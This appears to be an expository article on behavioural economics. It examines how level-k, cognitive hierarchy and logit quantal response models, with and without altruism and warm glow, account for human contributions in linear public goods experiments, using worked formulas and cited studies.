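# Level-k, Cognitive Hierarchy and Quantal Response Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Experiments

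## The public goods game and three ways to relax full rationality

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone contributes everything, but each member earns most by keeping everything and sharing in what the others contribute, which economists call free riding. Researchers use the game as a small-scale model of problems such as air pollution, tax payment and public health, where people benefit whether or not they contribute. They have run hundreds of versions since the 1970s.

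Standard game theory predicts that nobody gives anything in a public goods game. In the laboratory, people give roughly half of what they have the first time they play, and less as they play again. One family of explanations appeals to generosity. Another holds that people do not reason as standard theory assumes. Perhaps they think only a step or two ahead about what others will do, as in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, or perhaps they tend towards better options without reliably choosing the best one, as in quantal response equilibrium. Researchers developed these three models for games in general, so how well they explain giving is an open question.

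### The linear game

Take four players. Each starts with an endowment of 20 tokens, and each token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to every one of the four, the giver included. If player $i$ gives $x_i$ tokens, that player earns

$$\pi_i = 20 - x_i + 0.4\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4).$$

In general, we write $w$ for the endowment, $n$ for the number of players, and $m$ for the marginal per capita return, which is the amount each player gets back from one token in the pool (0.4 in the example).

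A player who keeps a token earns 1 from it. A token given to the pool returns 0.4 to each of the four players, so the giver loses 0.6 while the group receives 1.6. If all four keep everything, each earns 20. If all four give everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each earns 32. A player who keeps everything while the other three give everything earns 44, and the others earn 24 each. A player who gives everything while the other three keep everything earns 8, and the others earn 28 each.

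The other three players' gifts add the same amount to a player's earnings whatever that player gives, so giving one token less always gains the player 0.6. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do. The game thus has only one Nash equilibrium (a set of choices in which each player's choice is best given everyone else's), in which all four give zero. The same argument holds for any $m$ below 1. If $m$ is also above $1/n$, here a quarter, giving nothing lowers the group's total earnings.

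Dominance makes the game unusually easy for a selfish player, who does not need to predict what the others will contribute. A player with badly wrong beliefs about the other three still gives nothing, as long as they calculate their own payoffs correctly.

### What players do

Ledyard's *Public Goods* (1993) surveyed the first two decades of experiments and described the typical result with a game close to the one above. Four students get 5 dollars each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into the common pool. Some give nothing, some give all 5 dollars, and others give an amount in between. The total contribution is usually between 8 and 12 dollars out of a possible 20.

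That figure has held up well. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, by Burton-Chellew and West, pooled 237 linear games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. Average giving was 49% of the endowment in the first round, or about 10 tokens in the example, and then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. A ten-round game that followed this average would end at around 27%.

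Contributions rarely fall to zero. Ledyard thought that even the most determined experimenter could not push them much below 10%, and *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) notes that complete free riding usually does not appear even after as many as 60 rounds. *The stability of conditional cooperation* reviews evidence that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game also starts higher than selfish players would choose, declines when strangers repeat the game, and seldom vanishes.

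Players also give more when $m$ is higher. Ledyard listed this among the few effects he considered strong and replicable, and cited an experiment in which Kim and Walker raised $m$ during a session from 0.02 to 0.05 and later to 0.07, and giving rose each time. *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003) confirmed the effect in a meta-analysis of 27 studies and 711 groups. The effect is harder to reconcile with the standard prediction than the fact that people give at all, because that prediction is zero at every $m$ below 1, so changing $m$ within that range should make no difference. *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023) also found the effect in one-shot games, comparing an $m$ of 0.4 with one of 0.8, but mentions an online experiment by another team that did not.

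The effect of group size is less clear. Ledyard rated its overall effect as zero. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested far larger groups than anyone had before without deception. In the early version that Ledyard reviewed, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10 when $m$ was 0.3, but size made no difference when $m$ was 0.75. Most of these students played for course credit, though some cash sessions with 40 players gave similar results. Gächter and Marino Fages compared groups of 3, 9 and 30 and found no effect of size once they held $m$ fixed. They read the recent literature as showing that larger groups give more when $m$ is low, and that this effect disappears or reverses when $m$ is high. Predicting a group-size effect at low $m$ should therefore count somewhat in a model's favor, and failing to predict one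 at higher $m$ should not count much against it.

Zelmer also finds that experienced players give less, as do players who are asked beforehand what they expect others to give. Both results would make sense if thinking harder about the game led people towards giving nothing, although the question about expectations might equally well remind people that some of their partners will free ride.

### Three assumptions behind the zero

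The standard prediction for a game assumes that players choose the option with the highest payoff given their beliefs, that their beliefs about the other players are correct, and that they care only about their own money. Game theorists often call the first two assumptions best response and mutual consistency, as in the chapter *Cognitive Hierarchy*. The third is about what people want, and the theory works just as well with other preferences.

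Each of the models below gives up one assumption and keeps the other two.

| Model | Chooses the best option? | Correct beliefs about others? | Only own money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | yes | yes | yes |
| Level-k | yes, above level 0 | no: everyone else is one step behind | yes |
| Cognitive hierarchy | yes, above level 0 | no: everyone else is at some lower level | yes |
| Quantal response equilibrium | no: better options more often | yes | yes |
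| Social preferences | yes | yes | no |

In the linear game, contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, so the prediction of zero contributions does not depend on players' beliefs about each other. This limits what the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models can add to the analysis of this game.

### Steps of reasoning

Limited reasoning is easiest to see in a different game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of about 50 and should pick 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, one who expects 22 should pick 15, and so on. Continued indefinitely, this reasoning leads to 0, and everyone choosing 0 is the Nash equilibrium.

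Rosemarie Nagel published the classic experiment on this game in 1995, with groups of fifteen to eighteen students. In the two-thirds version, first guesses averaged about 37 and hardly anyone started below 10. Many guesses clustered near 33 and 22, as one would expect from people who reason one or two steps and stop.

In the level-k model, a level-0 player is the assumed starting point and usually chooses uniformly at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Researchers then estimate the share of the population at each level. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) presents a common version, descended from work by Nagel and by Costa-Gomes and colleagues. It stops at level 2 and gives levels 1 and 2 each a probability of choosing something other than the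 best response. Players ignore other people's errors when they form their beliefs.

A level-2 player oddly believes that everyone else reasons exactly one step. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) relaxes this assumption. In its model, a player at level $k$ best responds to a mixture of all lower levels, weighted by their true relative frequencies. Players still believe that nobody else reasons as far as they do, so their beliefs remain wrong, but the error shrinks at higher levels because those beliefs leave out fewer people.

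To fix the proportions, Camerer and colleagues assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, so that the share of players at level $k$ is

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Under this formula the ratio of level-$k$ players to level-$(k-1)$ players is $\tau/k$, which shrinks as $k$ grows. The justification, in the working paper *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, is that each further step puts more strain on working memory, so fewer people manage it. One number then describes the whole population.

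Camerer and colleagues found that a $\tau$ of about 1.5 fits data from many games. At that value, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and the remaining 7% higher. In the guessing game, level-1 players still guess 33. A level-2 player now believes that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% guess 33. That player expects an average of 40 and so guesses 27, compared with 22 in the level-k model. A level-3 player guesses 24 instead of 15. The population average is roughly 34, a little below the average Nagel observed.

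The value of 1.5 is uncertain. Wright and Leyton-Brown re-estimated $\tau$ on data from ten experimental studies of two-player games and got a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59. A $\tau$ in that range puts between 55 and 60% of the population at level 0, where players choose at random. A random chooser in the linear game gives half the endowment on average, so the two estimates lead to quite different predictions about giving.

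### Noisy choice

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) comes from psychophysics. Psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce asked people to judge which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder, and people made more mistakes when the difference was smaller. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea from there into economics, where differences in expected earnings replace differences in brightness or loudness. In QRE, players choose better options more often than worse ones, and they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their expected earnings.

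McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, modeled games between such players, where each player's earnings depend on the others' noisy choices. They assumed that everyone knows how often everyone else will choose each option, mistakes included, and responds noisily to those frequencies.

Goeree and colleagues use a small example to illustrate the requirement that beliefs match behaviour. Players choose between two locations. Location 2 always pays 0.5. Location 1 gets crowded and pays $V - p$, where $p$ is the probability that another player goes there. Players follow Luce's rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is its payoff divided by the sum of the payoffs. Let $V = 5/3$. If everyone believes $p$ is 1/2, location 1 pays 7/6 and players go there 70% of the time, so the belief is wrong. If everyone believes $p$ is 2/3, location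 1 pays 1 and players go there with probability $1/1.5 = 2/3$. This is the equilibrium, because belief and behaviour agree.

Luce's rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes its predictions. Most applied work therefore uses the logit form:

$$\Pr(x) = \frac{\exp(\pi^e(x)/\mu)}{\sum_y \exp(\pi^e(y)/\mu)}.$$

$\pi^e(x)$ is what a player expects to earn from option $x$, the sum runs over all the options, and $\mu$ is the error parameter. An equilibrium under this rule is a logit equilibrium. Some papers use the precision $\lambda = 1/\mu$ instead. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in expected earnings. If one of two options pays a token more than the other, a player with $\mu = 1$ picks it 73% of the time, one with $\mu = 5$ only 55% of the time, and one with $\mu = 0.2$ more than 99% of the time. As $\mu$ goes to infinity,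 all options become equally likely. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as $\mu$ goes to zero, the logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, and that in almost all games with several Nash equilibria, this limit selects one of them.

Multiplying all payoffs by a constant changes the prediction, and Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that larger stakes have the same effect as a smaller $\mu$. This is a flaw if one thinks utility has no natural scale, but it is realistic if people take more care when more money is involved. Ledyard reports that raising the stakes in these dilemmas while holding $m$ fixed lowers giving, a finding he calls systematic though not often replicated.

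$\mu$ can be interpreted in two ways. It may measure mistakes caused by confusion or bad arithmetic. Or players may be maximising perfectly, and $\mu$ measures variation in moods and tastes that the experimenter cannot see and has to treat as random. McKelvey and Palfrey leaned towards the second interpretation. As Anderson and colleagues observe, the two are mathematically equivalent, so an estimate of $\mu$ cannot by itself show that anyone was confused.

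Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model combines limited steps of reasoning, as in level-k, with noisy choice, as in QRE. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted five models to one part of their data and tested them on the rest, and this hybrid predicted best. They concluded that the two ideas capture separate features of behaviour. Their evidence covers only two-player games, so extending the result to a group of four is a reasonable guess.

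### Caring about other people's money

Most people would first drop the remaining assumption, that players want only their own money. Economists have several ways of dropping it, and the differences matter. Under altruism, a player puts a weight $\alpha$ on each token that another player earns. In the running example, giving one token costs the player 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, so an altruist gives if $1.2\alpha$ exceeds 0.6, or $\alpha$ exceeds one half. Under warm glow, a player enjoys the act of giving, whatever good it does, and gives if the pleasure per token, $\gamma$, exceeds 0.6.

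Group size helps distinguish altruism from warm glow. With ten players instead of four and $m$ still at 0.4, each contributed token gives the other players a total of 3.6, so an $\alpha$ above one sixth is enough to make contributing worthwhile. The condition for warm glow does not change. Anderson and colleagues therefore treat the extra giving in larger groups at low $m$ as persuasive evidence for altruism.

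Altruism and warm glow compete with models of limited reasoning because they explain the same contributions without assuming any error. According to Ledyard, subjects either trade off their own earnings against a wish to cooperate, or they make mistakes, do not care, are bored and choose at random. Burton-Chellew and West report that estimates of the share of confused players range from about half in early studies to between 4 and 10% in later ones, though they themselves favor confusion as the explanation.

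Yet social preferences also have to be combined with these models to fit the data. The altruist in the example gives all 20 tokens or none, depending on whether $\alpha$ is above or below one half, and the same holds for warm glow. Real players often give 5 or 10. Adding noise to altruism spreads the choices out, which is one reason Anderson and colleagues combine the two in a single model.

Conditional cooperators give more when others give more or seem likely to. Giving zero is no longer dominant for them, so their beliefs about others matter. If all four players want to match the average of the other three, any common amount from 0 to 20 tokens is an equilibrium, and each player's contribution depends on what they expect the others to give. Such a player who believes the others choose at random will expect them to give 10 tokens on average and will also give 10.

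## What the models predict when giving nothing is always best

In the game with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, a level-1 player believes that the other three choose at random and so will contribute about 30 tokens in total. A level-2 player in the level-k model expects them to contribute nothing. Giving nothing is the best response to either belief, so both players give nothing, as does every higher level. In both the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, therefore, only level-0 players give anything in this game.

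### Only level 0 gives

This follows from two properties of the cognitive hierarchy model that Camerer and colleagues point out. Players who think at least one step never choose a dominated option, provided level 0 chooses every option some of the time. And once players at one level make an equilibrium choice, players at every higher level make it too. Players reach equilibrium at level 1 in the linear public goods game, whereas getting there takes many steps in the guessing game. The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models differ in what players at level 2 and above believe, but those beliefs don't change anyone's choice here, so the two models make the same prediction for a given share of level-0 players.

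Average giving is the share of players at level 0 times half the endowment, because a player who chooses uniformly at random gives half on average:

$$\text{average giving} = f(0)\times\frac{w}{2} = e^{-\tau}\,\frac{w}{2}.$$

With $\tau = 1.5$, the value Camerer and colleagues recommend, 22% of players are at level 0 and average giving is 11% of the endowment, or about 2 tokens out of 20. The table shows the results for other values of $\tau$.

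| Mean level $\tau$ | Share at level 0 | Average giving | Players giving exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 11% | 79% |
| 0.55 | 58% | 29% | 45% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 40% | 24% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 49% | 7% |

The second row uses the middle of the range that Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated from two-player games. Its prediction is well below the 49% that people give in the first round, the round these models are meant for. The models predict 40%, roughly the average by the fifth round of a typical experiment, only if four in five people are level 0 and ignore the payoffs altogether. They match the first round only if almost everyone is level 0.

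The prisoner's dilemma is a public goods game with two players who can give everything or nothing. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and Moreno, 2016) works out the cognitive hierarchy prediction for it. Level-0 players cooperate half the time whatever the payoffs, and everyone else defects, so the predicted cooperation rate at $\tau = 1.5$ is again 11%.

A $\tau$ close to zero may be less absurd than it sounds. Camerer and colleagues also ran the guessing game with only two players, using 24 students at Caltech, a highly selective university, and 24 at Pasadena City College, a community college. In this version, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 never does worse than any other guess, and everyone above level 0 should choose it. The Caltech students guessed 21.7 on average, which gives a fitted $\tau$ of 0.8, compared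 with 1.8 for Caltech students in the three-player version, where 0 is not dominant. The community college students guessed 54.2 on average, and the best-fitting $\tau$ was 0. The samples are small, but many people evidently miss a dominant strategy, including people who seem to reason a step or two in games without one.

But if that is what happens in the public goods game, then $\tau$ no longer measures steps of reasoning about others and reflects only how many people failed to notice that free riding pays. Describing those people as random choosers is also a problem, because givers respond to the marginal per capita return.

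In the model, average giving does not change with $m$ while $m$ is below 1. Level-0 players ignore payoffs and everyone else gives zero, so the average is 11% whether $m$ is 0.05 or 0.95. When $m$ is exactly 1, a token earns the same wherever the player puts it. Camerer and colleagues assume that indifferent players randomise, so average giving jumps to 50%. Just above 1, everyone from level 1 up gives everything, and the average jumps again to 89%. In the experiments reviewed by Ledyard and by Zelmer, however, giving rises with $m$ even when $m$ is well below 1.

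Group size does not enter the formula either. This is a smaller problem for the model, because group size has only a weak effect once $m$ is high, but the model cannot predict that people give more in larger groups when $m$ is low.

One could let $\tau$ depend on the incentives. In one guessing game, Camerer and colleagues estimated a $\tau$ about twice as high when the stakes were four times as large, which suggests that people think harder when more money is involved. Giving a token costs more when $m$ is low, so people might think harder then, and fewer of them would be at level 0. This would correctly predict less giving when $m$ is low. But for giving to rise from 30% to 40% of the endowment, the share of level-0 players would have to rise from 60% to 80%, and nobody has a theory of how $m$ would cause that. Camerer and colleagues leave the question of what determines $\tau$ to future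 work.

### Choosing a different level 0

By convention, level-0 players are assumed to choose uniformly at random. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) reports that almost every study using these models makes this assumption. Some researchers instead have level-0 players choose whatever stands out, and others pick by hand one or two "anchor" strategies that a naive player might choose.

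Suppose level-0 players in the public goods game give everything, perhaps because the instructions describe the pool as the group's project. Average giving at $\tau = 1.5$ is then 22%, and a $\tau$ of 0.71 reproduces the first-round average of 49%. The implied population, with 49% level-0 players, is more reasonable than one with 98% random players. Players at higher levels still give nothing, whatever level 0 does, because free riding is the best response to any belief. The predicted pattern of giving is therefore the pattern the researcher assumed for level 0, scaled down by $f(0)$. The model can predict that giving rises with $m$ only if the researcher assumes that level-0 players give more when $m$ is higher.

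Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, object to this practice in general. Without a rule for deriving level 0 from the description of a game, they write, the approach has the flavor of "doing theory with a dummy variable." A fair test would fix the level-0 rule in one game and apply it to others, as Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden tried to do across a coordination game, a discoordination game and a hide-and-seek game. In the linear game, a level-0 player who gives everything, or gives in proportion to $m$, looks very much like a cooperative person relabeled as level 0.

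It is also unclear whether level-0 players exist. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, treats level 0 as a starting point that may exist only in the minds of higher-level players, who imagine a naive opponent and respond to it. On that reading the population begins at level 1, and predicted giving in the linear game is zero, as in Nash equilibrium. But Burchardi and Penczynski had teammates in a guessing game send each other messages explaining their reasoning, and the level-0 play that some people proposed was close to the level-0 play that more sophisticated people attributed to others. So some people do reason like level 0, at least in the guessing game, though four fifths of the population would be a large share.

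### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Adding errors to level-k helps only if the chance of an error depends on how much it lowers the player's payoff. In the version Wright and Leyton-Brown use, players at levels 1 and 2 sometimes fail to choose the best response and instead pick one of the other options at random, with equal probability. In the running example, a player who makes an error gives 10.5 tokens on average. A high enough error rate can produce any average up to about half the endowment, but the rate is the same at every $m$, because players are as likely to make an error that lowers their payoff a lot as one that lowers it a little.

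Logit choice ties the errors to their cost. Anderson and colleagues worked out what follows in the linear game. Take a player who expects the others to give $G$ tokens in total. If the player gives $x$, their expected earnings are

$$\pi^e(x) = w - x + mx + mG.$$

The logit rule makes the probability of each $x$ proportional to $\exp(\pi^e(x)/\mu)$, and that expression splits into two factors:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{w + mG}{\mu}\right)\times\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-m)\,x}{\mu}\right).$$

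The left-hand factor is the same for every $x$. It appears in the numerator of the logit formula and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and $G$ disappears with it. What the player expects of the others has no effect on what the player does. If tokens are divisible, the amounts a player gives follow the density

$$f(x) = \frac{s\,e^{-sx}}{1-e^{-sw}}, \qquad s = \frac{1-m}{\mu}, \qquad 0 \le x \le w.$$

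This is an exponential distribution cut off at the endowment. The quantity $s$ is the cost of giving one token, measured against the noise in the player's choices. Average giving is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{s} - \frac{w}{e^{sw}-1}.$$

If the error parameter is 6 tokens, $s$ is 0.6/6 = 0.1 at $m = 0.4$. Giving 10 tokens is then about 37% as likely as giving nothing, giving all 20 is about 14% as likely, and the average gift is 6.9 tokens. At $m = 0.75$, $s$ falls to about 0.042 and the average gift rises to 8.6. Restricting players to whole tokens, as most experiments do, lowers the average at $m = 0.4$ to 6.6.

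Noise produces giving because zero is the lowest possible gift, so any error by a player aiming at zero means giving something. The best choice is zero at every $m$ below 1, but $m$ still matters because a higher $m$ reduces the loss from giving by mistake.

With whole tokens and $\mu = 6$, the logit model predicts that about 11% of players give exactly nothing, compared with 79% in the cognitive hierarchy model at $\tau = 1.5$. It predicts that 1.5% give everything and the rest fall in between, with fewer players at higher contributions. Anderson and colleagues describe most people in the standard game as splitting their tokens, with relatively few giving everything or nothing, which fits the logit curve much better. But the logit curve falls all the way from zero, so it has trouble accounting for the people who give everything in Ledyard's typical experiment.

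### What changes giving in the logit equilibrium

Anderson and colleagues prove several results about this distribution. When they say that giving rises, they mean that the probability of giving more than any particular amount rises, not just that the average rises.

Giving rises with $m$. It also rises with noise as long as $m$ is below 1. The table shows both effects for an endowment of 20 tokens.

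| Error parameter $\mu$ (tokens) | Average gift, $m = 0.3$ | Average gift, $m = 0.4$ | Average gift, $m = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The bottom row is a problem for the selfish version of the model. To reach the first-round average of 49% at $m = 0.4$, the error parameter has to be about 100 tokens, five times the player's endowment. Choice is then nearly random, and raising $m$ from 0.4 to 0.75 increases predicted average giving only from 49.0% to 49.6%. Yet Gächter and Marino Fages found a clear difference between an $m$ of 0.4 and one of 0.8 in games that people played only once. Selfish noise can account for a high level of giving or for a strong response to $m$, but it is hard to see how it could account for both at once. It does better with the lower levels of giving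 seen later in an experiment, where the same change in $m$ has a sizeable predicted effect.

Predicted giving rises with the endowment, but less than proportionally. With $\mu = 6$ and $m = 0.4$, a player with 20 tokens gives 6.9 on average (34%), and a player with 40 gives 9.3 (23%). However large the endowment, the average gift never exceeds $1/s$, here 10 tokens. The evidence on endowments available to Anderson and colleagues came from a game with a different payoff structure, in which Laury and colleagues found that people with larger endowments gave more.

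Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the error parameter. Doubling the money value of every token reduces $\mu$ from 6 tokens to 3 in the example, and average giving falls from 6.9 to 4.6, in line with the drop Ledyard reported.

Group size has no effect, because neither the formula for $s$ nor the density contains $n$.

When $m$ is above 1, the predictions reverse. Giving everything is now the dominant strategy, so players can only err by giving too little, and more noise lowers average giving. At $m = 1.6$ and $\mu = 6$, average giving is 13.1 tokens, as far above the midpoint as 6.9 is below it. People in experiments do give less than everything when $m$ is above 1. Noise can explain this shortfall, but altruism by itself cannot, because an altruist has even more reason to give than a selfish player does.

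### The half-endowment ceiling

In the selfish logit equilibrium, average giving is between zero and half the endowment when $m$ is below 1, and between half and all of it when $m$ is above 1. Anderson and colleagues call this the "sandwich" property. It holds for each person, even if some make noisier choices than others, so a selfish player who makes many decisions at an $m$ below 1 should give less than half the endowment on average.

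Crawford's main complaint about quantal response equilibrium is that its fit depends heavily on the assumed shape of the errors, such as the logit form, and that theory offers little guidance about that shape. He cites work by Haile and co-authors showing that, with no restriction on the errors, the model can fit any single set of choices perfectly.

The ceiling survives that objection because it requires only that people choose a better option at least as often as a worse one. In the linear game smaller gifts always pay more, so the probabilities must fall or stay level as the gift grows, and the average gift cannot exceed the midpoint. The prediction that giving rises with $m$ needs a stronger assumption, because the ranking of the options is the same at every $m$ below 1. Suppose each option's payoff includes a random disturbance whose distribution does not depend on $m$. For any given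 draw of the disturbances, raising $m$ makes giving cheaper, which can move the player's best option up but never down. Giving therefore rises with $m$ whatever the distribution. Only the exponential curve, and hence the exact numbers in the table, depend on logit.

Anderson and colleagues looked at the last five rounds of linear games with an $m$ of 0.3, from experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams. Groups of 4 gave 6% of their endowment, groups of 10 gave 23%, and groups of 40 gave 58%. The quantal response model with selfish players cannot produce the 58% at any value of $\mu$, because its predicted contributions never exceed half the endowment. The cognitive hierarchy model with a random level 0 cannot produce it either, since even a population made up entirely of level-0 players gives only half.

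### Adding altruism and warm glow

To get past the ceiling, something has to make giving worthwhile for at least some players. Anderson and colleagues add an altruism parameter $\alpha$ and a warm-glow parameter $\gamma$ to the player's utility. Each token a player gives pays $m$ to each of the $n-1$ others, so it adds $m(n-1)\alpha$ through altruism and $\gamma$ through warm glow. The density keeps its form, with

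$$s = \frac{1 - m - \gamma - m(n-1)\alpha}{\mu}.$$

Without noise, the sign of the numerator determines whether players give nothing or everything. Once choices are noisy, it determines only whether larger gifts are less or more likely than smaller ones. When $s$ is negative, larger gifts are more likely and average giving is above half the endowment.

Altruism makes average giving depend on group size. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, so that a player values another person's token at a fifth of their own, with $m$ still at 0.4 and $\mu$ at 6. Average giving is 8.0 tokens in a group of 4 and 10.7 in a group of 10, which is above the ceiling of half the endowment. The net return from giving, including its altruistic value, turns positive when the group exceeds $1 + (1-m)/(\alpha m)$ people, here 8.5. The effect of warm glow does not depend on group size. With a $\gamma$ of 0.24 and no altruism, average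 giving is 8.0 tokens in groups of 4, 10 and 100. A warm glow above 0.6 would lift giving past half the endowment, whatever the group size.

The pattern of 6%, 23% and 58% in groups of 4, 10 and 40 therefore points towards altruism. But the formula multiplies altruism by $m$, so group size should matter more when $m$ is high. With the same $\alpha$ and $\mu$, the predicted increase from 4 to 10 players is 2.6 tokens at $m = 0.4$ and 4.0 tokens at $m = 0.75$. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments show the opposite, with a group-size effect at $m = 0.3$ and none at $m = 0.75$.

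A single experiment with fixed $m$ and $n$ cannot separate altruism from error, because both affect predicted giving only through $s$. In the running example, $s$ is 0.1 both for a selfish player with an error parameter of 6 and for a player with an altruism parameter of 0.25 and an error parameter of 3, so the model predicts the same distribution of giving for each. Researchers who estimate $\alpha$ and $\mu$ therefore pool experiments with different values of $m$ or $n$.

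### Depth of reasoning drops out

If everyone above level 0 has logit noise with the same error parameter $\mu$, level-k and quantal response equilibrium predict exactly the same giving in the linear game. Level-1 players believe the others choose at random, level-2 players believe the others are noisy level-1 players, and so on up the levels, while players in a logit equilibrium hold correct beliefs. Because $G$ cancels, these beliefs don't affect giving, and all of these players follow the exponential density above.

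Noisy introspection, a model that Goeree and Holt proposed in *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004), shows how far this goes. It is designed for games that people play only once, where nobody has had a chance to learn what others do. A player responds noisily to a belief about what the others will choose. That belief is itself a noisy response to a further belief, about what the others expect, and so on through ever deeper layers. The noise grows with depth, on the idea that it is harder to think about what someone thinks about what someone thinks. Write $\phi_\mu(q)$ for the logit response, with error parameter $\mu$, to the belief $q$. The prediction is then

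$$\phi = \lim_{n\to\infty}\phi_{\mu_0}\bigl(\phi_{\mu_1}(\cdots\phi_{\mu_n}(q)\cdots)\bigr), \qquad \mu_0 \le \mu_1 \le \cdots \to \infty.$$

Because the deepest layers are almost random, the chain's starting belief $q$ does not matter, and the prediction is unique even in games with several equilibria. Goeree and Holt estimated the model on 37 one-shot matrix games. Wright and Leyton-Brown tested a version that multiplies the noise by a fixed factor at each layer. This factor is a second parameter that describes how quickly a person's reasoning becomes noisier.

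The other models are special cases, as the paper on the 11–20 game shows. Suppose a player has error parameter $\mu$ for the first $k$ layers and infinite noise after that. With $\mu = 0$, this is a level-$k$ player with a random level 0. With the same $\mu$ at infinitely many layers, the chain leads to a quantal response equilibrium if it converges. In the linear game, the logit response is the same whatever the player believes about others, so giving depends only on the outermost layer's parameter, $\mu_0$, and not on how many layers the player reasons through.

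The same thing happens to other refinements. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, study players who differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs. In one version, everyone knows the true distribution of these differences. In the other, people underestimate how responsive others are, much as in the cognitive hierarchy model. The two versions make the same predictions in the linear game, because each player's giving depends only on their own responsiveness. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) builds an equilibrium in which players choose noisily and guard against the possibility that their beliefs are wrong. Guarding against wrong beliefs would change nothing for a selfish player in the linear game, since giving nothing is best whatever they believe.

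Only level-0 players behave differently, choosing at random while everyone else follows the exponential curve, and even they are hard to detect. If 22% of players are at level 0 and the rest have $\mu = 6$, average giving is 7.6 tokens, the same as in a logit equilibrium with no level-0 players and $\mu = 8$. The two distributions differ slightly in shape, so a researcher with a large enough sample could in principle tell them apart, but would need to be very confident about the exact form of the noise.

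This weakens arguments on both sides of the dispute between the two families of models. Crawford's objections to quantal response equilibrium do not apply in the linear game, where a logit player need not think about the others at all, though they are serious in most games. He argues that the model is psychologically implausible because people adopt it when ordinary equilibrium reasoning seems too demanding, yet it asks players to find an equilibrium among noisy distributions, which is harder. He adds that it assumes people who cannot work out their own best choice know exactly how error-prone the others are. A good fit in the linear game is also no evidence that people hold the correct beliefs that distinguish quantal response equilibrium from its rivals. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) report in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* that level-k and cognitive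 hierarchy models often predict first responses better than equilibrium does, but their evidence comes from games in which a player's beliefs about others affect what they should do.

### Games in which depth shows

Measuring depth of reasoning therefore requires a game in which the best choice depends on what the others do. A small change in the payoffs of a two-person game is enough. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues analyse the snowdrift game, in which it is best to do the opposite of the other player. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and that if only one cooperates, the cooperator earns 1.4 and the defector 2.2. A level-1 player thinks the other is equally likely to do either, expects 1.7 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting, and cooperates. With $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% are level-1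 players who cooperate, so that 80% cooperate overall. The level-2 player expects 1.88 from cooperating and 1.96 from defecting, and defects. A level-3 player takes those defectors into account and cooperates again. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the frequency of defection therefore gives some information about how many players stop at level 2.

The 11–20 game shows how such a design can separate noise from depth. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The naive choice is 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. Most of the choices Goeree and colleagues observed among 72 students in Zurich corresponded to levels 1 to 3. They then laid the amounts out in a row of boxes in a different order and paid the bonus for choosing the box just to the left of the other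 player's. In one arrangement 19 was at the far left and 20 at the far right, with the other amounts falling from left to right between them. Only a level-9 player should choose 19 in this arrangement, but many people did. Choosing 19 pays only one token less than choosing 20, and if the others' choices are scattered there is some chance of the bonus. Level-k players who expect the others to choose precisely would not consider that chance, even if errors are added to their choices afterwards. The students also reported what they expected others to choose, and mostly spread their guesses over three to seven boxes, so they were expecting noise and responding to it.

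Other players' choices can matter in a public goods game for several reasons. The experimenter can let the return on the pool fall as the pool grows, and Anderson and colleagues find that the logit density then depends on expected giving. The experimenter can also require a minimum number of givers, so that a single gift may be wasted or may decide whether the good is provided. In *Cognitive hierarchies in threshold public good games*, İriş, Lee and Ozkes find that level-1 players' choices are crucial to whether the group provides the good. Beliefs also matter in the unmodified linear game if the players are conditional cooperators, since they have to predict what others will give in order to match it.

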